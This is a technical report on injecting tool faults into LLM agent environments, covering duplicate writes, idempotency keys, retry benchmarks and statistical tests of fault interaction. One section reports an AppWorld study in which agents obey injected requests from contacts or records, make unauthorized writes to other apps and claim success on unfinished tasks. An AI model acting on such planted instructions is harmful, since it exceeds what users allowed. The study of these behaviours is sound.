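Li tested both remedies on late commits with four models. Under the waiting policies, software delayed a repeated write for a set time plus the documented lag, then checked whether the original had gone through. The table shows the share of exactly-once successes.

| Policy | Success, 90 s delay | Success, 40 s to 2 h delay | Average time with the longer delays |
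|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 min |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys available on every write | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |
| Keys available, software attaches them | 93% | 94% | 1.5 min |

Waiting works well when the wait is longer than the delay. With the fixed 90-second delay, a two-minute wait succeeded 99% of the time, more often than keys did. But when delays can reach two hours, some writes are still in transit after an hour's wait. A hypothetical policy that knew exactly how long to wait succeeded 99% of the time but took 19.5 minutes on average.

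Offering keys on every write reduced the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4% without new training. In LIMBO's normal contract, only 2 of the 11 kinds of write that need a key accept one. When all 11 did, agents attached keys in 98% of episodes, and duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for redeliveries.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that used keys wrongly. The 432 late-commit retries that reused the original key created no duplicates. But adding a key only on the retry cannot protect a first attempt that was sent without one, and 68% of the 56 retries of this kind created a duplicate. In two other cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both created duplicates. Agents that will work with keys therefore need to practise attaching one to the first attempt.

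The agent also can't tell from a key whether its write took effect. One configuration in Xu's experiment kept the protection against duplicates but removed the check with the service after a failure. On Linux, it produced no repeated effects in 100 trials with lost or late responses, but all 100 outcomes remained ambiguous.

Software can also check whether the first write went through before it allows a retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor and Phadke, 2026) combined such checks with idempotency keys and found significantly fewer duplicates at a similar rate of task success. Li found that checking without keys made little difference. The share of tasks completed exactly once rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest of four models and stayed about the same for the other three, which already tended to check for themselves.

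### When a retry is justified

An agent can make a bad decision and still get the right result. If it sends a charge again without checking and the original happened to fail, the customer pays once, as intended. RetryBench, the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, scores the decision separately from its result. It accepts a retry under this rule:

justified = protected by the original key, OR for every world w that fits the evidence: the original attempt has ended in w AND had no effect in w

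An idempotency key prevents a retry from creating a duplicate only if it belongs to the same operation with the same content and the service still has it on record. Without this protection, a retry is safe only if the evidence shows that the first request has not taken effect and no longer can. A list of charges that might be out of date shows neither, even if the charge is missing from it.

RetryBench then replays the same decision in three hidden worlds that fit the evidence. The table gives the final number of effects, which should be one.

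| Decision | Original failed | Original still running | Original done, read is stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues used this method on four software tasks, such as opening an issue or publishing a release. When the prompt showed only the valid key, GPT-5.6 Luna reused it in all 40 decisions. When the prompt also offered an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the invalid one in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. Replaying the 11 invalid-key retries in the three worlds gave 22 duplicates and 11 correct results. A score based on the final state would have counted those 11 results as successes, which is a problem for any training that rewards a retry because it worked. Two other GPT-5.6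 models, Sol and Terra, chose the valid key every time.

RetryBench tests only one decision at a time, and an agent that doesn't retry at first may still do so later. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol left all 128 decisions unresolved. In LIMBO, where agents could make up to 40 calls, a model of the same name duplicated the write in 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a training episode should probably continue for a while after the timeout.

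### The moment of failure

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compares each faulty run with a fault-free run from the same starting point, which separates failure to recover from inability to do the task. The main study tested two small Llama models on 12 workflows, and in each workflow the faulty run lost the acknowledgement of a write. The models completed 83.54% of the fault-free runs. When the fault-free run succeeded, the matching faulty run succeeded only 46.72% of the time.

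Those figures combine three recovery methods. With the simplest method, which resends a failed call up to three times, 53.33% of trials ended with a duplicate. The rate depended heavily on the service. In five workflows without any protection, all 400 trials produced duplicates. A database migration produced none, because the database rejected a second copy.

Sah and colleagues also moved the failure to different points in the write, this time with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. With simple retries, the agents recovered in 78.44% of cases when the failure came before the write and in 21.48% when it came after. When the failure interrupted a write with several parts, the agents never recovered with simple retries or with a key on each call, because a key can stop a step from happening twice but doesn't repair a half-finished change.

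For lost acknowledgements, the remedy was the same as in LIMBO. When every service honoured keys, recovery reached 97.24% and no duplicates occurred in 960 trials. In an earlier test with the same two models, the software attached keys but many services ignored them, and recovery reached only 33.20%. UndoBench also injects one fault per run, and Sah and colleagues leave simultaneous and cascading faults to future work.

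### What a fault description must contain

A single "timeout rate" covers cases in which the right response is to retry, to do nothing, or to ask for help. The table lists what a developer must specify for an environment to produce these cases on purpose. The values in the last column are illustrative.

| Item | What to specify | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden outcome | How often the write fails, executes, executes late, executes in part or executes twice | 50% fail, 30% execute, 20% execute late |
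| Target call | The tool and arguments that the fault applies to | The charge for this invoice |
| Order | Which matching call the fault hits, and its place relative to other faults | First charge, before the agent checks the list |
| Delay | Time until a late write takes effect, and any promised maximum | 40 to 300 seconds, no promised maximum |
| Persistence | Whether the fault also affects later calls | First attempt only |
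| Read lag | How far each query is behind | List of charges 120 seconds behind |
| Key support | Whether the service honours keys, and for how long | No keys |
| Automatic client retries | Which errors the software retries, how often, and with which key | None |

The target and order matter because an agent may never make the call that triggers the fault. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which injects one fault per trial, timeouts could affect any tool and occurred in 99% of their trials. Two faults tied to a specific tool occurred in only 71% and 74%. An environment should therefore record whether a fault occurred, or the gate will count some episodes without one as evidence of robustness.

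How long a fault persists affects whether a retry works. Iannillo and colleagues distinguish permanent faults, transient faults that clear on their own, and intermittent faults that come and go in bursts. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout succeeds half of the time, while a retry after damaged output always returns the same damage. When the operation is a write, a persistent fault can lead to several duplicates. If every acknowledgement is lost and the service doesn't honour idempotency keys, an original charge and three retries result in four charges.

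Data on how often faults occur in real use is hard to find. Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on discussions in 1,774 public repositories of tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In that mix, 91.3% of faults were permanent and under 1% were transient. But people are more likely to report a fault that persists, so these shares describe bug reports better than daily operation.

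Key support is also hard to determine from a tool's standard description. MCP has a hint that marks a tool as safe to call repeatedly, but Trofimov and Novikov point out that this hint supplies no key. They examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools and found no standard field for specifying how a key works. The developer has to look for this in each tool's own inputs and documentation. The time limit also matters, because a key offers no protection once the service has deleted it.

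The description should include automatic retries because they can create a duplicate before the agent knows of any problem. In LIMBO, software that silently retried timeouts and server errors reduced exactly-once success from 72% to 50%. Software can also change the agent's decisions. When Li's protective software announced that it would check before any repeat, GPT-6 Sol asked for human help in 3% of late commits instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The software's check couldn't detect a write still in transit.

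Finally, the description should specify which faults tend to occur together. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define each possible outcome by its reply, its delay and how many effects it produces. By default they treat the outcomes of different operations as independent, as ADR does with its parameters, so correlated failures need a separate joint description.

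### How often two faults meet

Suppose a task has ten writes. Each has a 5% chance of timing out and, independently, a 5% chance that a check on it returns old data. The chance that a given fault occurs at least once in the episode is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Both faults therefore occur somewhere in about 16% of episodes (0.40 × 0.40). In the invoice example, though, the stale read has to concern the same charge that timed out. For any one write, the chance of both is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, and the chance that this happens to at least one of the ten is

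1 − (1 − 0.0025)¹⁰ ≈ 2.5%

In a buffer of 240 boundary tests at these rates, about 39 would contain both faults, but only about 6 would have them on the same write. A developer who counts all 39 as practice with the compound fault overestimates the amount of practice more than sixfold.

Raising the fault rates is an inefficient way to get more of these cases. For half of all episodes to have both faults on the same write, each rate would have to rise to about 26%. Each fault would then occur in 95% of episodes, so the agent would hardly ever see a task without timeouts. It's more efficient to deliberately attach both faults to the same write, much as LIMBO attaches its single fault to a chosen call.

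Timeouts and stale checks occur together more often if they have a common cause, such as an overloaded database. If half of the timed-out writes also had stale checks, both faults would affect the same write in 22% of episodes instead of 2.5%.

A timeout and an out-of-date list may do no harm even when they affect the same write. If the original charge failed, the agent needs to send it again, so the out-of-date list makes no difference. If the service honours idempotency keys and the agent reuses the original one, a retry is harmless whatever the list shows. The agent might also wait until the list is up to date. If half of the timed-out charges take effect, only about 3 of the 240 tests have both faults on the same write and a charge that a retry could duplicate. To show that the faults interact and don't just occur together, a developer has to compare the agent's results under both faults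 with its results under each fault alone.

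## Measuring whether faults interact

A developer can find out whether two faults interact by running the same tasks under four conditions: with no fault, with fault A alone, with fault B alone, and with both. The developer uses the first three results to predict how the agent would do with both faults if they didn't interact. If the agent does worse than predicted, the combination does harm that the separate faults don't explain. If it does better, the faults overlap, or one of them makes the other less harmful.

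The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose tasks in which both faults can affect the same write, and attach them to that write.
2. Run every task under all four conditions, with the same starting state, random seeds and number of repeats.
3. Score every run by the same rule, such as exactly-once success.
4. Calculate a predicted success rate for the combination from the other three conditions.
5. Compare the actual rate with the prediction, and the difference with its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance.

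A seed is the starting point of a random number generator. Two runs with the same seed get the same random draws, such as the same delay before a late write takes effect.

Suppose the agent has to charge a customer and then report the month's total. Fault A is a lost acknowledgement, where the charge takes effect but the call times out. Fault B is an out-of-date list of charges, which can make the total wrong even without fault A. The success rates below are invented for illustration.

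| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No fault (S₀) | 0.95 |
| Lost acknowledgement only (S_A) | 0.85 |
| Out-of-date list only (S_B) | 0.80 |
| Both (S_AB) | 0.50 |

### Two predictions from the parts

The additive prediction subtracts both losses from the success rate without faults:

S₀ − (S₀ − S_A) − (S₀ − S_B) = S_A + S_B − S₀ = 0.70

The multiplicative prediction assumes that each fault leaves the agent with a fixed share of its successes:

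S₀ × (S_A / S₀) × (S_B / S₀) = S_A × S_B / S₀ ≈ 0.72

Without faults, the agent succeeds 95% of the time. The lost acknowledgement alone leaves 89% of those successes, and the out-of-date list alone leaves 84%. If the faults don't interact, multiplying these fractions predicts a success rate of about 72% with both present, while adding the two separate drops predicts 70%. The actual rate is 50%, which is 22 percentage points below the multiplicative prediction and 20 below the additive one.

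The additive prediction is correct if the two faults break different tasks. It also suits questions about total damage, because a developer who pays for every duplicate charge wants to know how many more to expect per thousand invoices. The multiplicative prediction suits an agent that has to get past both faults, when getting past one doesn't affect its chance of getting past the other. Unlike the additive prediction, it can't fall below zero.

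When both faults lower success, the multiplicative prediction exceeds the additive one by (S₀ − S_A)(S₀ − S_B)/S₀. The gap is less than 0.02 in the example, but it grows quickly with the losses. If each fault alone cut success from 0.95 to 0.50, the additive prediction would be 0.05 and the multiplicative one 0.26. An actual rate of 0.15 would be better than the additive prediction but worse than the multiplicative one. A developer should therefore choose which prediction to use before seeing the combined result, and preferably report both.

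If one fault is harmless alone, the choice between the two predictions makes no difference. For example, when the task is only to charge the customer, an out-of-date list has no effect unless a call times out, so S_B equals S₀. Both predictions then equal S_A, and any drop below S_A when both faults are present is due to interaction.

### How many episodes it takes

With n independent episodes in each condition, the standard error of the additive difference is

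SE = √( [S₀(1 − S₀) + S_A(1 − S_A) + S_B(1 − S_B) + S_AB(1 − S_AB)] / n )

With 200 episodes per condition, the standard error is √(0.585/200), or about 0.054, so the shortfall of 0.20 is about 3.7 standard errors. Without any interaction, chance would produce a difference of more than two standard errors only about 5% of the time, so this is strong evidence of an interaction. In the multiplicative comparison, the actual rate is about 4.2 standard errors below the prediction on a logarithmic scale.

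Small interactions take many more episodes to detect. If the combined success rate were 0.65, the additive shortfall would be 0.05, which would equal two standard errors with 900 episodes per condition. Even then, the measured shortfall would be below two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires almost 1,800 episodes per condition.

An ADR buffer holds 240 episodes, which would be enough to detect an interaction of about 0.10 in this example. But a buffer from an ordinary boundary test mixes many values of the other faults, so its results can't be used for any of the four conditions.

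Tests of several fault pairs can share baseline runs. The four faults in the invoice agent's curriculum form six pairs, which need one condition without faults, four with one fault and six with two. At 200 episodes each, these 11 conditions take 2,200 episodes, compared with 4,800 for six separate experiments. A false alarm is more likely with six comparisons than with one, so a pair that only just reaches two standard errors is worth retesting on new tasks.

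### What pairing changes

The calculation above treats the four groups of episodes as unrelated. If every task runs under all four conditions, the developer can instead calculate the interaction for each task and average the results:

dᵢ = (success with both) − (success with A) − (success with B) + (success with neither)

This removes differences in difficulty that affect all four runs equally. A task that always fails or always succeeds has a dᵢ of 0. The average is the same as before, but its standard error now comes from how much dᵢ varies between tasks.

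How much pairing helps depends on how consistently the agent behaves. Suppose it always gets the same result on the same task under the same condition. The rates in the example could then come from this mix of tasks: 5% fail under every condition, another 10% fail whenever the acknowledgement is lost, another 15% fail whenever the list is out of date, 20% fail only with both faults, and 50% never fail. dᵢ is −1 for the tasks that fail only with both faults and 0 for all others. With 200 tasks, the standard error falls from 0.054 to 0.028, and the developer can see which tasks to examine. At the other extreme, if all tasks are equally hard and each result is pure chance, pairing makes no difference.

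In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only removing a tool clearly reduced recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%. The effects of timeouts, renamed arguments and corrupted values were within the normal variation between runs. A developer who compared single runs would have attributed many ordinary differences to the faults.

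Identical seeds don't remove this variation. Iannillo and colleagues compared runs with the same task and seed, but the model-serving software still introduced randomness. Their fault schedule also depended on the agent's earlier calls, so once two runs diverge, the same seed can put a fault on a different call. This is another reason to attach faults to a chosen write.

Their baseline is worth copying, though. They ran the fault-free condition through the same injection software with the faults switched off, so that any effect of the software itself would be the same with and without faults.

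Extra runs of the same tasks can't substitute for a wider set of tasks. Ten runs of each of 20 tasks give 200 episodes per condition, but if the faults interact on only some kinds of work, those episodes are weak evidence about tasks outside those 20. It is safer to average dᵢ over each task's runs and treat the 20 averages as the sample.

### Keeping the conditions comparable

An interaction between two faults looks smaller when either fault doesn't occur in every run. The two tool-specific faults in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* occurred in 71% and 74% of their trials. If a developer combined them and they occurred independently, both would be present in about 53% of the runs, and a true interaction of 0.20 would appear as about 0.11.

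Leaving out the runs in which the fault never occurred can distort the comparison. For example, if the fault is an out-of-date list of charges, only agents careful enough to check the list will encounter it. The remaining runs with the fault will then be mostly careful ones, while the condition without faults will still include both careful and careless runs. It's better to put the fault in a call that every solution has to make, or to report the results for all runs alongside those for the affected runs.

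The combined condition also has to be solvable. A second fault could leave the agent with no safe way to finish, for example by blocking the only person it could ask about a late commit. A large shortfall would then reflect the task rather than a weakness in the agent. Running all four conditions with a scripted policy that knows the right recovery would reveal this.

### Four hazards in one task

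The most direct evidence on agents comes from Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*. They used 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated world of nine everyday apps, and made up to six versions of each task. One version had no hazard, up to four had a single hazard each, and one had all the hazards that fitted the task. The user's instruction and the correct final state stayed the same across versions. Sixteen models completed 202,290 runs.

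| Version of the task | Average pass rate | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| No hazard | 69.5% | – |
| A contact asks for a change to the user's task | 37.7% | 31.8 |
| Text in a record asks for an unrelated action | 62.8% | 6.7 |
| A message asks for a write in an app the task doesn't need | 53.6% | 15.9 |
| A write returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it took effect | 56.6% | 12.9 |
| All hazards together | 31.3% | 38.2 |

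The four separate drops add up to 67.3 points, far more than the 38.2-point drop with the hazards together. The additive prediction would leave a pass rate of about 2%, and for some models it is negative. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, passed 92.5% of tasks without hazards, and its four separate drops add up to 125.5 points. The multiplicative prediction is 21.4% on average, still well below the actual 31.3%, and the actual rate was higher than this prediction for all 16 models.

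Lia and Roy Dipta suggest that the hazards often break the same tasks. A task that already fails because the agent obeyed a contact can't fail again because of a lost write. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered agents' instructions, procedures, earlier context and tool descriptions one at a time, and found that these alterations also tended to affect some of the same tasks. After they controlled for the model and its normal performance, the losses from different alterations had correlations between 0.13 and 0.66 across tasks.

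Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because four models did better with all the hazards than with the contact's request alone. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, passed 45.6% of tasks with only the request and 56.0% with all of them. Some failures were also less common when all the hazards were present. Agents obeyed the contact in 36.5% of runs, down from 43.1% when the request was the only hazard, and unauthorized writes to other apps fell from 24.5% to 17.9%. Perhaps several odd requests in one inbox make an agent more suspicious of each, but the experiment didn't test this.

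Even so, combining hazards seems to have produced new failures. Lia and Roy Dipta looked for seven kinds of failure, such as obeying the contact, mishandling the lost write or claiming success on an unfinished task. Of the failures they flagged in the combined runs, 18.9% occurred in none of the matching single-hazard runs, and another 21.1% occurred in more than one of them.

A failure can become less common overall yet occur in new tasks. Suppose an agent obeys the contact in 43 of 100 tasks when that is the only hazard, and in 37 when all four hazards are present. If 30 tasks fail in both versions, 13 of the original failures have disappeared and 7 new ones have appeared, making up 18.9% of the failures in the combined version. An average interaction can hide both changes, so a developer should count new and disappeared failures as well as the net difference.

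The 18.9% is an upper limit, as Lia and Roy Dipta point out. They matched each combined run with the single-hazard runs that had the same attempt number, but the attempts were independent. If an agent mishandles a lost write half the time by chance, half of its failures in the combined version will have no counterpart in the matching run, even if the other hazards had no effect. The figure covers the 13 models that made four attempts at each version. A stricter count would include only failures that were missing from all four attempts with each single hazard.

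The experiment can't show which hazards interact, because it didn't test each pair separately, and 591 of the 618 combined versions contained all four hazards. It also can't show how a lost acknowledgement combines with an out-of-date list, because only one of the four hazards is a tool fault. A developer would have to test those two faults together to find out.

The choice of score also matters, because a run can pass despite a duplicate effect. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 had to send $200 to each of eight coworkers, and the first payment went through but returned an error. The agent checked and moved on in one attempt but paid the same person twice in another, and AppWorld's own evaluator passed both. In the version with only this hazard, 20.6% of runs with a duplicate effect still passed across all the models. An interaction calculated from pass rates would miss the harm in those runs,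 so a developer who worries about double charges should also compare duplicate rates across the four conditions.

### Old errors in the agent's context

Two faults could interact even if they affect different writes, because the agent still has the first error message in its context when the next problem arrives. In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) tested how failed actions left in the context affect performance, using the small open model Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, the model completed 40.1% of tasks when its history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text.

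This comparison doesn't show that the earlier errors caused the later failures, since hard tasks produce both. To isolate the effect of the errors, Wang and colleagues took unfinished runs at a quarter and at half of their length and continued them from the same state with the same number of actions left. In some continuations they first inserted one to three failed actions with their error messages, and in others the same amount of neutral text. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with an unaltered history.

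| Turns inserted | Failed actions, at a quarter / half | Neutral text, at a quarter / half | Extra loss from failed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 / −4.3 | −0.9 / −2.3 | 3.8 / 2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 / −6.0 | −3.8 / −3.0 | 1.9 / 3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 / −8.8 | −5.6 / −5.9 | 2.6 / 2.9 |

Neutral text also does harm, and with three turns it accounts for about two thirds of the loss. The remaining 1.9 to 3.8 points come from the content of the failures. This extra loss doesn't grow steadily with the number of failures, so the experiment provides no evidence that each additional error does more harm than the one before.

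Wang and colleagues also deleted failed actions already in the history. Removing one raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and removing two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0 points. The larger gain is hard to compare with the other results because deletion also shortens the context, and because only runs with at least two failures could be included in that test.

This is a plausible way for one fault to make another worse, but it doesn't test interaction, because the inserted failures were invalid actions that changed nothing in the simulated house and no second fault followed. A direct test would insert a resolved timeout into some histories and then expose the agent to a lost acknowledgement. In the earlier example, a 3-point effect would take about 2,500 independent episodes per condition to reach two standard errors. Continuing from the same saved state, as Wang and colleagues did, should reduce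 that number because the runs have more in common.

Deleting old errors is also riskier with tool faults than in ALFWorld. An invalid household action leaves the world unchanged, so the agent loses little when the record of that action is deleted. A timeout message may be the agent's only sign that a charge could already exist. If software removes the message, the agent might send the charge again because of the deletion itself.

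### When the direction varies

Faults can interact differently in different models or tasks. In *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the four-condition design to test four language models on questions from six benchmarks. They rewrote the questions with grammar and word choices found among people learning English as a second language (ESL), added typing errors, or did both.

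The combination usually lowered scores more than either change alone, but its relation to the sum of the separate losses varied. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the combined loss was 11 points smaller than the sum for LLaMA-3-8B and close to the sum for the other three models. On AlpacaFarm, where a language model chooses the better of two answers, the combined loss was slightly larger than the sum for all four. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 0 to 5, it was 0.12 smaller than the sum for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.15 larger for DeepSeek-V3.2. (The study's interaction score is positive when the combined loss is smaller than the sum, so its sign is the opposite of a shortfall.)

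Two cases from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much the prediction can matter. Both combine the rewriting based on Arabic speakers' English with the highest rate of typing errors. The predictions are this report's own calculations from the published accuracies.

| Model | Clean | Rewritten | Typing errors | Both | Additive prediction | Multiplicative prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
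| GPT-5.2 | 96.8% | 71.7% | 91.0% | 64.6% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 76.9% | 54.5% | 58.1% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 41.2% |

GPT-5.2 did worse than both the additive and multiplicative predictions. LLaMA-3-8B did slightly better than the additive prediction but 4 points worse than the multiplicative one, so whether its losses reinforced each other depends on which prediction is used as the baseline. Both models were within 2 points of the additive prediction, and differences that small could easily be chance.

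Some of the altered questions had also lost information. Human raters judged that the rewriting preserved the meaning and key facts in 60% to 73% of cases, depending on the language setting, and in 63% of cases at the highest rate of typing errors. Part of each loss therefore comes from questions that had become harder or impossible to answer correctly, like a fault combination that leaves no safe way to finish a task.

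These experiments changed the wording of questions, so they don't predict how timeouts and stale reads will combine. But they are a reason not to assume that an interaction measured in one model will hold in another, or in a later checkpoint of the same agent. Because the agent changes during a curriculum, a pair of faults that was harmless at one stage may need to be measured again later.

### Coarse grids and single-fault tests

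A developer could also measure success over a grid of severities to find where an interaction begins. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) proposes a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), for this purpose. This is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task when the task's wording is altered to degree ε and tool faults have intensity λ. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, with two runs, the probability fell from 96.88% with neither alterations nor faults to 84.0% with both at their highest tested levels.

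The grid behind this surface is coarse, with three levels of wording and two levels of faults. At each point, each model attempted 20 tasks with two agent designs, twice each, for a total of 80 episodes. With success rates in this range, the standard error of an additive interaction would be more than 6 percentage points even if the episodes were independent, so only an interaction of about 13 points or more could be distinguished from noise. The grid also couldn't detect a problem that starts at a fault level of 0.9, because its only fault levels are 0 and 0.2.

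*ReliabilityBench* also compares single faults with a mixture. Agents passed 98.75% of episodes with only timeouts, 97.5% with only partial responses, 93.75% with only rate limits, and 96.25% with mixed faults. Gupta suggests that mixed faults partly cancel each other out, but the mixture beat rate limits by only 77 successes to 75, out of 80 episodes each. The mixture also kept the overall fault intensity the same, so it replaced some rate limits with milder faults. Simple averaging would therefore produce a result between the best and worst single fault. Measuring an interaction requires a combined condition that adds the full amount of fault B to the full amount of fault A.

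The same problem affects any test with a single mixed profile. Iannillo and colleagues found that their mixture of faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But their experiment had no conditions that would separate the effects of particular combinations from the effect of each fault.

Many other tests use only one fault at a time. LIMBO, UndoBench and *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* all inject one per run. *SSCBench* (2026) says a typical evaluation intervenes at a single eligible tool interaction, and *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) notes that existing evaluations often focus on single sources of noise. *AgentPerturb* applies each of its 12 kinds of alteration separately. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave compound noise to future work.

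These designs already contain most of what a four-condition comparison needs. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, for example, runs each of its 30 tasks once without faults and once with each compatible fault type. A task compatible with all nine fault types would need ten runs, and testing every pair of faults would add 36 more, before any repeats.

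## Choosing which combinations to test

Five faults with four severity levels each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. At 240 episodes per combination, testing them all would take 245,760 episodes. Sixteen tests are enough to include every pair of levels once, and 64 are enough for every triple. Running only the 16 tests makes sense if few failures need three or more conditions, or if the developer knows where to look for the ones that do.

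### Covering arrays

A covering array of strength t is a small set of tests in which every combination of values of any t factors appears at least once. Here each factor is a fault, and its values are severity levels. The smallest useful example has three faults, each either on or off.

| Test | Lost acknowledgement | Out-of-date list | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
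| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of on and off, so these four tests cover every pair. *Combinatorial Software Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009) uses an array of the same shape to check a program on two operating systems, two processors and two network protocols. The array leaves out four of the eight combinations: the one with all three faults and the three with a single fault. If the agent fails test 4, the developer still has to run each of that test's two faults alone to find out whether they interact.

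The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten on-off factors have 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover every pair, as Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, and 13 cover every triple. The number of tests grows roughly as vᵗ, where v is the number of levels per factor and t is the number of factors in each combination to be covered, but only logarithmically with the total number of factors. According to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a system with 40 to 50 factors may need only a few dozen more tests than one with 20. Adding another fault to an environment therefore requires far fewer extra tests than dividing each fault into finer levels.

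The next array covers every pair of levels for five faults, each at levels 0 to 3. Four are the invoice agent's timeout rate, commit delay, read lag and rate-limit frequency, and the fifth is the server error rate. The row gives the commit delay and the column gives the read lag. The three digits in each cell are the levels of timeouts, rate limits and server errors, in that order.

| | Read lag 0 | Read lag 1 | Read lag 2 | Read lag 3 |
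|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Commit delay 0** | 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 | 2 2 2 | 3 3 3 |
| **Commit delay 1** | 1 2 3 | 0 3 2 | 3 0 1 | 2 1 0 |
| **Commit delay 2** | 2 3 1 | 3 2 0 | 0 1 3 | 1 0 2 |
| **Commit delay 3** | 3 1 2 | 2 0 3 | 1 3 0 | 0 2 1 |

Each pair of levels from two different faults appears in exactly one test. For example, the only test with timeouts at 3 and rate limits at 2 has a commit delay of 2 and a read lag of 1. No smaller array could cover every pair, because any two faults have 16 pairs of levels. If the developer drew 16 tests at random instead, each pair would have a 36% chance of never appearing.

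The bottom right cell shows the weakness of covering only pairs. It is the only test with both the commit delay and the read lag at their highest level, but its timeout rate is 0. A commit delay applies only to writes that time out, so this test can't produce a late charge alongside an out-of-date list. The duplicate charge needs three settings at once, and this array covers only a quarter of the triples. The 64-test array would include a test with all three faults at level 3.

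### Combinations that cannot occur

A developer can exclude meaningless tests with a constraint, such as "if the timeout rate is 0, the commit delay is 0". This removes 192 of the 1,024 combinations and makes three of the 16 tests invalid. Deleting those three would also lose valid pairs. For example, the bottom right cell is the only test with a read lag of 3 and no timeouts. The developer can instead replace each invalid test with two. The first keeps the commit delay and raises the timeout rate to 3, and the second keeps the timeout rate at 0 and sets the commit delay to 0. The resulting 19 tests cover every valid pair, and one of them now has timeouts, commit delay and read lag all at 3.

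Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, include constraints in their definition, which requires every valid combination of t values to appear in at least one valid test. In their example, a system with four settings has 36 configurations. A rule about one browser and one network type excludes two of them, and nine tests cover all valid pairs.

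For on-off factors without constraints, a formula gives the minimum number of tests needed to cover all pairs. When some pairs are forbidden, finding the smallest array is NP-hard, as Serra and colleagues note, so software usually relies on heuristics. For five faults this hardly matters, because running three extra tests adds little work. A wrong exclusion is more serious, because no test will cover the combinations it removes. The developer should exclude only combinations that the service makes impossible, not those that merely seem unlikely.

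### How many conditions a software failure needs

Studies of ordinary software support covering only small combinations. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, a microwave oven controller failure that occurs only at high power and a time of 20 minutes would count as two. They analysed 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of medical devices, a web browser and a web server. None of the failures needed more than six conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where much of this work took place, calls this pattern the interaction rule. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering all combinations of four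 to six factors for strong assurance, but adds that this cannot guarantee finding every defect.

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied software closer to the services behind an agent's tools. They randomly sampled 198 serious user-reported failures from five widely used distributed systems for storing and processing data, and counted the input events needed to trigger each failure.

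| Conditions or events needed | NASA system | Distributed systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 23% |
| 2 or fewer | 93% | 73% |
| 3 or fewer | 98% | 90% |

The NASA percentages come from the 2010 guide by Kuhn and colleagues. The two columns count different things. A condition is usually a value of one parameter, while an event is something that happens, such as a write or a service starting. An event can also have its own requirements, such as writing to a particular block of data. The samples differ too. The NASA errors were found during development, while the developers' tests had missed the failures in the distributed systems.

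Testing only pairs would therefore miss more than a quarter of the failures in the distributed systems. It also misses many bugs in some other software. Kuhn and colleagues report that, in an experimental NASA program that planned spacecraft operations, tests of all pairs found over 80% of two kinds of planning error but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

These figures may not carry over to a learned agent, partly because an agent can fail less consistently than a conventional program, which usually fails every time the right conditions hold. Yuan and colleagues found that 74% of the failures were certain to occur given the right sequence of inputs, so testing each combination once can expose many faults. An agent may fail at a combination only 30% of the time, so a single episode would miss the problem 70% of the time. Ten episodes would miss it only 3%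 of the time, but an agent that makes ordinary mistakes in 5% of episodes also fails at least once in ten episodes 40% of the time. The developer therefore has to run a batch of episodes for each test in an array and compare the batch's failure rate with a baseline.

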